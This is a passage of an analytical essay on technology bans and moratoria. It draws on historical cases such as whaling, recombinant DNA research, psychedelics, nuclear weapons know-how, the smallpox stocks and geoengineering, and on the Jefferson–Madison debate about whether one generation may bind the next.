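Recent changes in European nuclear policy show successors using their power of repeal. A Belgian law of 2003 prohibited new reactors and limited existing ones to 40 years of operation, and parliament repealed it in May 2025. Three other countries reopened the question that year:

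- The Swiss government proposed lifting a ban on new nuclear plants that voters had approved in 2017.
- The Danish government ordered a study of newer reactor designs, forty years after parliament excluded nuclear power from the country's energy planning.
- The Italian cabinet approved a bill to permit nuclear power again, although Italians had voted against it in referendums in 1987 and 2011.

These three efforts are still proposals or studies, and any of them could fail. The Belgian repeal is solid evidence that a ban with no end date can end, but it took 22 years. If the phase-out was a mistake from the start, Belgians have permanently lost two decades of whatever benefits they would have had without it.

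Governments also had reasons for the reversals besides learning that reactors were safer than people had feared. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made imported gas expensive and unreliable, and governments wanted electricity that would not add to global warming. A ban can therefore lose its justification when the alternatives get worse, even if nobody has learned anything new about the technology.

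After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium that took the country's oldest reactors offline. Within months, parliament passed a law to phase out nuclear power completely, and the last three reactors closed in 2023.

### Twelve historical moratoria

Herzog and Parson compared twelve moratoria to learn what a moratorium on climate engineering might achieve. No earlier study of moratoria had drawn on more than two cases. They included only suspensions that had taken effect since about the mid-twentieth century, that at least some supporters intended to be temporary or conditional, and that had attracted significant debate and an adequate literature. The table shows where each moratorium stood in 2016, when they wrote.

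| Suspended activity | Start | Position in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| New territorial claims in Antarctica | 1959 | In force |
| Antarctic mining | 1976 | In force, on stricter terms since 1991 |
| Nuclear weapons tests | 1958 | Abandoned in 1961; later national moratoria mostly observed |
| Drilling near the US–Mexico boundary in the Gulf | 2000 | Ended after a treaty on shared reservoirs |
| Dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea | 1983 | Replaced by a ban in 1993 |
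| Commercial whaling | 1986 | In force |
| Certain trade complaints about intellectual property | 1994 | Repeatedly extended |
| Recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 | Mostly lifted in 1975 |
| US funding for research on fetuses and embryos | 1974 | Lifted and reimposed; embryo restrictions renewed yearly |
| Human cloning in the US | 1997 | Funding restrictions and voluntary limits |
| Making viruses more dangerous for research | 2012 | Lifted in 2013; new US funding pause in 2014 |
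| EU approval of genetically modified crops | 1999 | Ended in 2004, with national bans remaining |

Of the twelve moratoria, three had ended with the activity resuming, one had become a ban, and eight survived in some form. Herzog and Parson sort moratoria by purpose, and some of the eight succeeded by lasting. The moratorium on Antarctic claims, for example, let states cooperate without resolving who owned what. They call this a bargaining moratorium, because it stops the parties from taking tempting steps that would wreck an agreement.

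Another kind of moratorium allows time to assess a risk and learn to control it, the purpose that matters for quasi-option value. Only the suspensions of recombinant DNA and virus research fully fit this description. The researchers who accepted the DNA moratorium wanted to resume their work, and they could study laboratory containment without performing the suspended experiments. Everyone complied, even those who thought the danger was exaggerated. The scientists who met at Asilomar then lifted most of the moratorium over the objections of a minority, but kept two kinds of experiment off limits.

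The virus moratorium went less smoothly, and its history suggests that neither imposing a moratorium nor lifting one may settle the matter. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in experiments that made bird flu transmissible between mammals. The pause lasted about a year, and critics complained that the researchers had spent it justifying themselves. After safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government suspended its funding for such work in 2014. It lifted that suspension in 2017, and President Trump ordered a new one in 2025.

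Moral opposition drove the restrictions on fetal research and contributed to the campaigns against whaling and dumping. New evidence had much less effect in these cases. The whaling commission's scientists concluded in 1990 that some whale stocks could sustain hunting. The member states declined to lift the moratorium until they had procedures for enforcing catch limits, and then never agreed to resume whaling. The chairman of the scientific committee resigned in protest.

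The moratorium still stands, though it has never stopped all commercial whaling. Norway formally objected to it and resumed commercial whaling in 1993, as the rules allow. Japan killed whales for years under an exception for research. In 2019 it left the commission, which proved easier than persuading the other members to change the rule, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

Members of the ocean dumping convention adopted their moratorium while they awaited an expert assessment due in 1985. The assessment reached no conclusion about low-level waste, so they extended the moratorium indefinitely and appointed another panel. Over six years that panel found no evidence of significant harm, but it added general statements about protecting the sea, and each side quoted the parts that supported its position. By 1993 political pressure had turned most governments against dumping, and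 the members banned it. Russia, which had continued dumping, changed its plans after Japan promised to help pay for a processing plant on land.

The DNA moratorium followed the economists' sequence of waiting, learning and then deciding, but the whaling and dumping moratoria did not. People who think an activity is wrong whatever its risks have no reason to change their minds when the risks turn out to be small.

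Other technology moratoria have also either ended quickly or shown no sign of ending. The nuclear powers' pause in testing broke down in 1961, but two years later a treaty permanently banned tests in the atmosphere. Many countries have moratoria or laws against cloning people and making heritable changes to human genes, and may never lift them. These prohibitions may be good, but they show that a restriction can last for decades without a legislature entrenching it.

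### Why a ban can outlast its reasons

The most basic cause is that a statute stays in force until somebody repeals it. People who want to keep a ban can do nothing, while people who want to lift it have to draft a bill, find time for it and build a majority in each chamber. If the ban no longer does any good but the harm it causes is small or hard to see, perhaps no legislator will think the effort worthwhile.

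An end date does not always reverse this advantage. Since the mid-1990s, a clause in an annual spending bill has restricted federal funding for research that destroys embryos. The clause expires every year, and Congress has renewed it each time. Legislators probably find it easier to keep last year's wording than to reopen an argument about embryos while passing a budget.

The coalition behind a ban can also keep it in force after its original justification no longer holds. Herzog and Parson note that people who oppose an activity on principle often cannot win a complete ban, so they seek a moratorium that will also attract people worried about risk. Good evidence of safety may later satisfy those worried about risk, but those opposed on principle may still have enough votes to block repeal.

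Long prohibitions also attach a stigma to what they prohibit, so researchers avoid the subject and politicians see little advantage in defending it. When France resumed nuclear testing in 1995, international protests soon led it to reinstate its moratorium. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, but Herzog and Parson report that by 2016 North Korea was the only nuclear-armed state without a moratorium, even though the comprehensive test ban treaty had not entered into force. In that case stigma supported a restriction that most people welcomed, but it could equally protect one that had become harmful.

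A ban may create organisations to enforce it. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines William Eskridge and John Ferejohn's theory of "superstatutes", exceptionally durable laws that grow out of successful social movements and acquire their own administrative apparatus. Inspectors and lawyers who enforce a technology ban would know more about its violations than about the benefits it prevented, and some of their jobs would depend on it. Legislators considering repeal would probably ask them for advice. This could plausibly help a ban persist, though none of the twelve moratoria is a clear case of an agency keeping a restriction alive for its own sake.

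The lack of an organisation can have the same effect. In 1975 the US government lifted its moratorium on funding fetal research, on condition that an ethics board reviewed certain proposals. The board's charter and funding expired in 1980 and nobody renewed them. Researchers who needed its approval could no longer get it, so the moratorium returned without a vote.

When several states share a ban, each may be afraid to lift it first. For example, ten states might each gain 5 if they all resumed an activity together, while the first to resume alone would lose 20 through boycotts and condemnation. All ten would be better off without the ban, but none would resume first. Poland and the three Baltic states, which border Russia, avoided this problem in March 2025, when their defence ministers jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty so that no government had to take the criticism alone.

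States may be afraid to be the first to leave a shared ban. But if the banned technology offers a large military or economic advantage, a state that suspects its rivals of preparing to leave has a reason to leave before them. The ban might therefore persist for decades and then collapse within months.

### What the record leaves out

Counting cases like these would give an unreliable estimate of the chance of repeal. Herzog and Parson excluded outright prohibitions, so their study cannot show how long permanent bans last. They also needed cases with a substantial literature, which uncontested moratoria are less likely to have.

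Looking only at the bans in force today creates a different distortion, because it overrepresents long bans. Suppose governments adopt ten moratoria a year, of which nine last one year and one lasts fifty. Once the pattern has settled, 9 short moratoria and 50 long ones will be in force on any given day. The long ones will make up about 85% of the moratoria in force but only 10% of those adopted. Recent bans are also a misleading sample, because many have not been in force long enough to outlast the reasons for them.

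Even a complete list would not be enough to estimate the first factor in s, the chance that successors repeal a ban when repeal is warranted. This is different from the share of all bans they repeal. If successors repeal 30 of 100 bans, and those 30 were the only ones that had outlived their reasons, the factor is 1. If 60 had outlived their reasons, and only 15 of the 30 repeals were among them, the factor is 0.25. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to judge each ban on its merits, including bans on technologies that nobody was able to study.

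A legislature that repeals a ban is not necessarily right to do so. It may lift a sound ban because an industry lobbied well or because voters forgot why their parents wanted it. The five states that left the landmine treaty may have been right that they needed mines to deter an invasion, but they left because of a new military threat, not because anyone had found that mines were less dangerous to civilians than the treaty's drafters believed.

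## Whether knowledge and skill survive a ban

Future generations gain little from the right to repeal a ban if they cannot tell whether the technology is safe, or if they no longer know how to build it. A ban can cause both problems, because people learn much of what they know about a technology by studying and using it.

In the worked example, waiting was worth 80 only because successors would learn the truth before they decided. If the ban stops the research that would have told them, they would still repeal the ban, because the technology looks good on average. They would regret the repeal one time in five. The ban is then worth 20, and the quasi-option value is zero.

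With a harm of 3,000, the average value of allowing the technology is −520. Successors who had learned nothing would therefore keep the ban, even in the four cases out of five where the technology is good, and would be no better off than under a ban they could not lift. If research continues and might establish in time whether the technology is good, the ban is worth 80 multiplied by the probability that it does.

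### Information that comes from research or use

Somebody usually has to spend money to get information, as Fisher and Hanemann concede, although Arrow and Fisher assumed that it arrives by itself. The problem is harder when people can learn only by developing. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, assumed that a decision-maker who leaves a piece of land alone learns nothing, while one who develops any part of it, however small, learns everything. Under that assumption, it is never best to leave all the land alone, and the decision-maker should develop either all of it or the smallest plot needed to learn.

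Fisher and Hanemann reply that, even where people can learn only by developing the land, the result depends on how much development learning takes. If it takes a good deal, the best first step may be to develop more than the smallest plot but less than the whole tract.

A small trial could be valuable in the worked example. Suppose a trial at one hundredth of full scale reveals in the first period whether the technology is good or bad, nobody can undo the trial, and its benefits and harms are proportional to its size. If the technology is bad, the trial does 3 of lasting harm instead of 300. Testing and then deciding is worth 79.5, while a ban that prevents all learning is worth 20. If the full-scale harm were 3,000, testing first would still be worth 74.1, but the ban would be better once the trial exceeded about 14% of full scale.

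The calculation fails for anything that spreads by itself. A gene drive is a genetic change designed to spread through a whole wild population, so a small outdoor trial could turn into a full release. The same might be true of a superintelligence that its developers could not contain. People have to learn about such technologies from laboratory work, models and weaker versions, which may not answer the main question.

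Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, studied cases that fall between Freeman's and those of Arrow and Fisher. In their model, information may arrive by itself, but developing more of the resource also raises the chance of getting it, as drilling deeper raises the chance of finding out whether there is oil. The testing value is what a decision-maker gains from also being able to learn by developing. It can lead someone to preserve more of the resource, because developing part of it becomes better than developing all of it. Permission to test a technology can therefore give someone inclined to release it at once a reason to hold most of it back.

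A ban on using a technology can also stop research that remains legal. Suppose a company would spend $30 million studying a product that might earn it $100 million. If the company sees only a one-in-ten chance that the ban will end in time, the expected earnings fall to $10 million and it abandons the study. Governments or charities could choose to fund the study instead, but more time helps only if someone does the research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes the same point about slowing AI development, where extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection.

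### Psychedelic research after 1970

Research on psychedelic drugs became rare even though it remained legal. Lester Grinspoon and James Bakalar, in *Psychedelic Drugs Reconsidered* (1979), counted more than a thousand clinical papers published between 1950 and the mid-1960s, covering about 40,000 patients. In 1970 Congress put LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of some mushrooms, in the most restricted drug category. A United Nations convention of 1971 extended similar controls to other countries. American scientists could still apply for permission to study the drugs in people, but by the end of the 1970s almost nobody was doing so.

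Human studies restarted slowly. In 1990 the psychiatrist Rick Strassman began giving DMT, a short-acting psychedelic, to about 60 volunteers. In 2006 Roland Griffiths and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published a study of psilocybin in 36 healthy people. In 2022 Guy Goodwin and colleagues reported a psilocybin trial with 233 patients whose depression had resisted other treatments. Three weeks after a single dose of 25 milligrams, scores on a 60-point depression scale had fallen by 12 points, compared with 5.4 points after a dose of 1 milligram. The company Compass Pathways reported a trial with 258 patients in 2025, in which the advantage over placebo was only 3.6 points.

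More than half a century after the law changed, researchers were still working out how well the treatment works. If it turns out to be useful, patients have lost decades of benefit, and even if it is mediocre, people could have found that out much sooner.

The 1970 law was not the only cause of the gap in research. The historian Matthew Oram has pointed to a 1962 American law that required manufacturers to prove a drug's effectiveness in controlled trials. That is difficult with LSD, because patients can usually tell whether they have taken it. Its manufacturer, Sandoz, also stopped supplying researchers in the mid-1960s. These problems were already hindering research before the ban, and nobody can say how much of the gap the ban caused.

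The old results survived better than the research programmes did. In 2012 Teri Krebs and Pål-Ørjan Johansen pooled six trials of LSD for alcoholism from 1966 to 1970, with 536 patients in total. Of the patients who had received LSD, 59% improved, against 38% of the others. The trial results had been in medical journals for four decades. Guiding a patient through a session is harder to learn from a journal. The Johns Hopkins group was fortunate that one of its members, the psychologist William Richards, had worked in a Maryland research programme until the 1970s and could teach the younger staff. If the gap had lasted another twenty years, the group might not have found anyone with that experience.

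### Can people forget how to build something?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that it is crucial even to a technology as well documented as the atomic bomb. They conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been uninvented, because anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the process.

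A version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* begins with the Los Alamos laboratory, where American scientists designed the first atomic bombs. The physics was largely settled by 1943. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, had thought that about three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to around 3,000 because so many practical tasks had turned out to be hard, such as casting high explosive into precise shapes without cracks or bubbles.

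MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of American weapons laboratories. Designers said their computer programs, some of them a million lines long, still left out important physics. They considered a prediction good if the explosion came within 25% of it. A new designer needed about five years to become useful, and in the late 1980s the United States had only around fifty good designers. One designer had tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

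Further evidence is that the Soviet Union and Britain each took at least as long to copy the American bomb design as the Americans had taken to invent it.

| Programme | Start | First test | Design help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description from a spy at Los Alamos |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
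| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Shredded but legible Soviet papers |

These dates are weaker evidence than they look, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Every country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. The countries also differed in how much they spent and how urgently they worked. America's second weapons laboratory, Livermore, had material available and could read the Los Alamos documents, yet its first two tests failed in 1953. But Livermore had deliberately chosen a different design, so its failures are weak evidence too.

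The interviews also have a weakness, because many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that computers could not replace their judgement supported their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that neither the few laboratory staff who favoured a test ban nor the computing specialists denied the role of tacit knowledge.

A more recent case supports the designers. In 2000 the US government began planning to refurbish an old warhead that contained a secret material code-named Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew how had left. The agency spent $69 million trying to solve its production problems. Los Alamos later explained that the original process had depended on an impurity whose importance the first makers had not recognised.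 They therefore could not have explained its importance in a manual.

Uninvention has limits, however. People who want to rebuild a weapon already know it can work, which the first inventors did not. They can learn related skills in the civilian nuclear industry or from other military work, and can now buy equipment that the first designers had to make. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

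An American experiment in the 1960s suggests the same. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded on paper in under three years. But they did not have to build it, and most of the difficulties at Los Alamos had come from building the bomb.

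Iraq's nuclear weapons programme is the best test of whether bought equipment can replace skill. Iraq acquired furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and weapons-related software from abroad, but after about fifteen years it had neither enough enriched uranium nor a finished design. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this partly to a lack of skilled staff. Another explanation is that an Israeli air raid in 1981 destroyed the reactor that may have been meant to supply the plutonium.

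A lost technology therefore seems more likely to be slow and expensive to recover than impossible to recover. In the worked example, if successors learn that the technology is good but have to spend 30 to rebuild it, the option is worth 0.8 × 70 = 56 instead of 80. If rebuilding costs 100 or more, they won't do it, and repeal is worth nothing. In the formula for what survives a ban, this cost lowers the second part of s, the ability to use the technology after repeal. Delay is most harmful when successors need the technology in an emergency.

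Supporters of nuclear disarmament want the skill of building weapons to disappear. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats irreversibility as a spectrum and looks for ways to move a disarmed state further along it, including the loss of tacit knowledge. Ritchie does not think anyone can guarantee the result, since a state that made rearmament a national priority would probably succeed if it accepted the time and cost. An obstacle that delays a reckless government by ten years is still valuable, but a ban cannot create it without also delaying a government that has good reasons to rearm.

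### The smallpox stocks

Giving something up can itself be irreversible. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and since then two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have held the remaining official stocks of the virus. WHO's members planned to destroy the stocks by the end of 1993, but postponed the date to 1995, then 1999, then 2002. In 2002 they allowed the laboratories to keep the stocks for research and set no new date. They have returned to the question several times since.

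Those who wanted to keep the smallpox virus argued that scientists might need it to develop drugs and better vaccines in case the disease returned. A government that keeps the stocks this year can still destroy them next year, but it cannot restore them once they are gone. Arrow and Fisher made the same argument for preserving wilderness.

Keeping the stocks also carries an irreversible risk, because the virus might escape. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after catching it in a building that contained a research laboratory. The case for waiting to destroy the stocks also weakens as research progresses. American regulators approved one smallpox drug in 2018 and another in 2021. Each success leaves less to learn from the live virus, and a delay meant to allow research can continue after most of the information has been gained.

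Destroying the smallpox stocks would also be less final now than in 1993. Scientists have published the virus's genetic sequence. In 2018 a Canadian team led by David Evans reported rebuilding horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company, at a cost of about $100,000. A skilled group could probably do the same with smallpox. If so, the world could still make more of the virus after destroying its stocks, but anyone else with the right equipment could make it too.

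### When a banned technology gets easier

The horsepox experiment shows how an option can become easier to exercise while a ban is in force. Scientists got better at making DNA because it was useful in medicine and agriculture, and the same methods made it easier to build dangerous viruses. This didn't require anyone to work on smallpox in the 1980s.

The same has happened with other technologies. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted in the 1990s that anyone could cheaply buy computers as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. Ritchie observes that a disarmed state with a mature civilian nuclear industry could rearm more easily than one without.

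A ban that was easy to enforce at first may therefore need stricter enforcement over time. AI could be an extreme case. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a system that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $24,000 to train in eight years, even if chips got no cheaper. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they would struggle to find every computer that could handle a $24,000 training run.

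The rate might not hold under a ban, since researchers discover many of these improvements by training large systems. Partly for this reason, some proposed AI treaties restrict research as well as training. But a ban can't easily cover every science that might help, so a government that wants to keep it effective would eventually have to watch more people or hold back neighbouring fields. If it held back those fields, later generations would lose them too, and the original estimate of 80 would understate the loss from the ban.

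Better monitoring may keep a ban enforceable, as long as detection improves faster than the banned technology gets cheaper. A ban is also easier to enforce when the technology depends on an input that is hard to make in secret. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, and controls on these materials have limited the spread of the bomb for decades even though its basic design is public. Copying a computer program requires no comparable material.

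Even if an option grows, successors may not be the ones to use it, because someone else could evade the ban and release the technology while successors are still deliberating over repeal. The loss of skill makes such a release less likely, but it also makes the technology harder for successors to use if they decide they want it. Whether skill decays faster than neighbouring sciences advance depends largely on how much the banned work overlaps with work that remains legal.

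### Banning research on solar geoengineering

Many people who oppose using solar geoengineering still support research on it. The best-studied method would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Scientists can study it using computer models and volcanic eruptions, such as that of Mount Pinatubo in 1991, which cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius. But Alan Robock and colleagues argued in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010) that nobody could fully test the method without deploying it, because the climate's natural variation would hide the effect of a small trial. If they are right, research can narrow the uncertainty but cannot give successors the complete answer they receive in the worked example.

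The main argument for starting geoengineering research early is that it would "arm the future". The philosopher Stephen Gardiner set it out in *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010). If countries fail to cut their emissions, people some decades from now may have to choose between catastrophic warming and geoengineering. Both would be bad, but geoengineering might be less bad, and they could choose it only if scientists begin the research now.

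Gardiner objected that today's emitters would be causing the emergency they claim to be preparing for. If they want to protect later generations, they can cut emissions. He also questioned why they should prepare by researching geoengineering, when richer countries could invest heavily in clean energy or set up a fund for the victims. And a choice between evils may leave a lasting moral stain on the people forced to make it, even if they choose correctly.

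These objections work well against someone who offers research as a substitute for cutting emissions, but they are less persuasive as reasons to leave future generations ignorant. People facing the emergency would still want to know whether geoengineering works, no matter who caused the emergency.

Gregor Betz also examined the argument in *The Case for Climate Engineering Research* (2012), reconstructing it to show which premises critics' objections attacked. One premise is that research has to begin now, which would be false if scientists could do the work quickly once an emergency was in sight. The experience of Los Alamos is a reason to doubt estimates of how quickly they could do it. Another premise is that the research will not do too much damage, for instance by encouraging governments to relax their efforts on emissions.

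A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much that second premise matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an emergency that does 100 of damage, and that research would allow successors to halve the damage. The expected damage is 20 without research and 10 with it, if the chance of an emergency stays the same. Research would leave successors worse off only if it raised that chance above 40%. Nobody knows the true figures, and reasonable people disagree about how strongly research affects climate policy.

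In 2022, Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering that would restrict research as well as use. They argued that no existing institution could govern the technology fairly, and that hopes for it would weaken efforts to cut emissions. They said they did not want to prohibit climate research as such. SRM360 nevertheless expects that the agreement could severely discourage research, partly because it would also oppose any step that treated the technology as a normal policy option.

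Biermann and colleagues have an answer to the complaint that a ban on research would destroy information. If no finding about particles or rainfall could make the technology governable, then no finding should change the decision, and information that cannot change a decision has no quasi-option value. This reasoning is sound if the premise is permanently true. But institutions change, and later generations with better ones would have reason to regret that the research was not done.

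Critics have made similar arguments. In a 2023 open letter, more than sixty scientists called for more research but said this was not support for deployment. Edward Parson and colleagues responded directly to the proposal in 2024 and argued for a debate better informed by evidence. African environment ministers, however, moved towards Biermann's position in 2023 by calling for a non-use agreement, although SRM360 reports that no country has adopted the one proposed in 2022.

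Several bodies have suggested banning the deployment of solar geoengineering while protecting research. Members of the UN biodiversity convention agreed to a non-binding text in 2010 that exempted small experiments. The Climate Overshoot Commission, an independent group, made a similar recommendation in 2023, and so did the European Commission's scientific advisers in 2024. SRM360 thinks such a moratorium could make research easier by reassuring the public that nobody was about to deploy the technology. Exempting research also makes the moratorium easier to lift, since most of these proposals require better scientific knowledge before lifting it.

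A moratorium might even attract money for research. Ali, in *The Science and Politics of Moratoria*, notes that scientists find moratoria easy to support partly because they can lead to further funding. Ali backed a moratorium on solar geoengineering but opposed one on deep-sea mining, mainly because an international authority already regulates that mining and nothing similar exists for geoengineering. If a moratorium is imposed because there is no such authority, ending it will require somebody to create one as well as research on particles.

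Bills in American states are blunter and would prohibit outdoor work of any size. According to SRM360, 37 states considered banning solar geoengineering between 2023 and July 2026, and many of the bills drew on a conspiracy theory about aircraft trails. Tennessee's law has had little practical effect so far because the spraying its sponsors wanted to stop was not happening.

Restrictions on public research may also change who holds the knowledge. In 2025 Stardust, an American-Israeli company developing reflective particles, raised $60 million from investors. If governments stopped funding research but private work continued elsewhere, future generations who wanted to know whether the technology was safe might have to rely on a company that hoped to sell it to them.

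## The objection that the dead should not rule the living

The worked example measures a ban's harm by what future generations lose, so even a ban that nobody can lift looks almost harmless if the technology had little chance of doing much good. Some people would still object that the people who made the ban decided the matter for others who had no say. This is the dead-hand objection, the complaint that the dead should not rule the living through rules that are hard to change.

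### Jefferson and Paine

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter dated 6 September 1789, Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He took it as self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and keep what it produces, without owning it or using it up.

Jefferson first applied this principle to public debt. He reasoned that if a whole generation came of age together at 21 and died together at 55, its members could rightly borrow for 34 years at the start but for only one year at 54. Real generations overlap, so he used a table of deaths by the French naturalist Buffon to calculate that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that no nation could rightly extend a debt beyond that term.

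By the same reasoning, every law and constitution expires after 19 years, and enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right". A legislature could therefore ban a technology for 19 years but not permanently. Adults live longer now, so the same calculation would probably give a limit of more than thirty years.

Jefferson expected the reply that a later generation can repeal a law it dislikes. He answered that the power to repeal would be as good as an expiry date only if a majority could always get its way without difficulty. In practice, he argued, representation is unequal, factions take over legislatures, and bribery corrupts them, so a law that expires is easier to control than one that needs repeal.

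Paine, in *The Rights of Man* (1791), called "governing beyond the grave" a form of tyranny. He was answering Edmund Burke, who had cited a parliamentary declaration from about a century earlier. In it, Parliament submitted the English people and their descendants to William and Mary for ever. Paine agreed that Parliament could act for the people it represented, but denied that any parliament could bind people "to the end of time".

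Paine accepted old ordinary laws more readily than Jefferson did. He thought an old law draws its force from living people who could repeal it but have not, because "the non-repealing passes for consent". A law declared unrepealable has no such support, because nobody can consent to a rule they have no power to reject. Jefferson would therefore object to any ban older than 19 years, while Paine would object only to a ban that successors could not lift.

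### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, dated 4 February 1790, Madison replied that the idea was great but not entirely compatible with "the course of human affairs". He argued that if a constitution expired on a fixed date, the country might have no government until people agreed on a new one. Frequent revision would also stir up factions and deprive the government of the respect people give old institutions. If ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse with them. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people who wanted the old rights back would fight those who wanted new ones.

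A lapse is even more dangerous when the law prevents something irreversible. A country that goes without a bankruptcy law for a month can pass a new one and repair most of the damage. But if a ban on releasing gene drives lapses for a month because legislators are arguing about something else, a laboratory may have time to release one that a new ban can't undo.

Madison also argued that the living owe something to the dead. Even if the earth in its natural state belongs to the living, the dead improved it, and people who enjoy the improvements should accept the obligations that come with them. For example, a nation may borrow money to repel an invasion, and descendants who grow up free of foreign rule have reason to help repay the loan. His test was whether the burdens one generation leaves to the next exceed the benefits.

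Whether a permanent ban passes this test depends on what it is compared with. When the harm in the worked example is 3,000, successors under a ban they cannot lift are 520 better off than if their predecessors had released the technology, but 80 worse off than if their predecessors had waited and learned. Madison could reasonably compare the debt with the conquest, because a nation under attack cannot put off its decision. People who could have passed a moratorium, however, cannot defend a permanent ban just by comparing it with release.

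Madison's last argument was about consent. Almost nobody has voted for most of the laws they live under, so he took their lack of dissent as consent. Without this tacit consent, he thought, even majority rule would have no basis, because people who reach adulthood have never agreed to let a majority decide for them. He still wrote that he would be pleased to see American legislators keep Jefferson's principle in view as "a salutary curb" against placing unjust or unnecessary burdens on their successors, though he had little hope that they would.

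### Sovereignty and forgone welfare

Philosophers now discuss the problem as intergenerational sovereignty, the claim of each generation to live under rules it can choose. Michael Otsuka asked in 2003 how a dead generation's laws could have any authority over the living citizens of the same country. Tremmel (2019), in *Whose constitution?*, calls a generation sovereign if it has a realistic chance to live under constitutional provisions it has chosen.

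Tremmel separates this concern from one about forgone welfare. A rule that once did good may come to do harm, and people who cannot change it will be worse off than they could have been. The two concerns often arise together but can arise separately. The table applies Tremmel's four cases to a technology ban that is very hard to lift.

| | Successors want to lift the ban | Successors are content with the ban |
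|---|---|---|
| **The ban does good** | They cannot make a change that would harm them | They have little to complain about |
| **The ban does harm** | They can see the harm but cannot end it | They lose benefits without knowing it |

If later generations can see that a ban does harm but cannot end it, both their welfare and their sovereignty suffer. If the ban protects them but they want to lift it, only their sovereignty suffers. Those who made the protective ban might defend it as precommitment, a limit on a later decision that they expected their successors to make badly. Tremmel objects that the successors did not impose this limit on themselves.

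It is less clear that successors have lost anything when they are content with a good ban. Tremmel asks whether people are less free if they cannot do something they neither want to do nor should do. One possible answer is yes, because governing yourself means being able to choose otherwise, even if you never do. On that view, even an unliftable ban that everyone supports is objectionable. People who care only about welfare would not object to such a ban, but would worry more about successors who are content with a harmful one because they do not know how it harms them.

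### The argument and its premises

The objection to permanent technology bans comes to this:

1. Each generation is entitled to live under rules it can choose.
2. A permanent ban takes away later generations' choice about the technology.
3. Later generations do not consent to the ban.
4. Nothing they gain from the ban justifies taking that choice away.
5. Therefore, people who pass a permanent ban wrong later generations.

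The first premise is more plausible if it entitles each generation to a fair chance to change the rules it inherits. It cannot entitle a generation to start without inherited rules, because generations overlap, and anyone who turns 18 tomorrow will live under thousands of laws that other people chose. Jefferson's scheme has the same problem, because someone who came of age just after a vote on the constitution would have to wait almost 19 years for the next one. Tremmel replies that ordinary elections cause a smaller version of this delay, and few people think that makes them illegitimate.

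Whether a permanent ban takes that chance away depends on how hard it is to lift. Suppose that 55% of voters, and of their representatives, want to lift one. They can do so if repeal takes a simple majority, but not if it takes three-quarters, when even 74% would be too few. A ban that a simple majority can repeal binds individual researchers and companies, who face penalties for breaking it, but it does not bind later generations collectively.

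Jefferson would answer that repeal is harder than it looks, even when it needs only a simple majority. That is true, but people who want to pass a new ban face the same obstacles. If a busy parliament cannot find time to lift an outdated prohibition, it may not find time to prohibit something dangerous either. Inertia favours whatever the current law is, which is a reason to review old laws of every kind, but it does not show that a repealable ban lets the dead rule the living.

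The wrong also seems to lie in how hard a rule is to change, because an entrenched permission raises the same objection as an entrenched ban. Tremmel's example of welfare lost to such a rule is the Second Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects the right to keep and bear arms. He argues that abolishing it could reduce gun deaths. A majority that wanted much stricter gun control would have the same complaint against the dead as a majority that wanted to lift a ban.

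The dead also seldom keep an entrenched rule in force by themselves. If lifting a ban takes a three-quarters vote, the ban survives because more than a quarter of living voters or legislators refuse to lift it. The dead gave that minority a veto, but its members choose to use it. The living have no say only when a rule cannot be amended at all.

Tremmel reports that the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai examined 735 past and present constitutions and found unamendable provisions in 28% of them. These provisions most often protect the system of government, and some protect a monarchy. People who entrench a rule may say they are doing it for their descendants, but many entrenched rules have also protected those in power.

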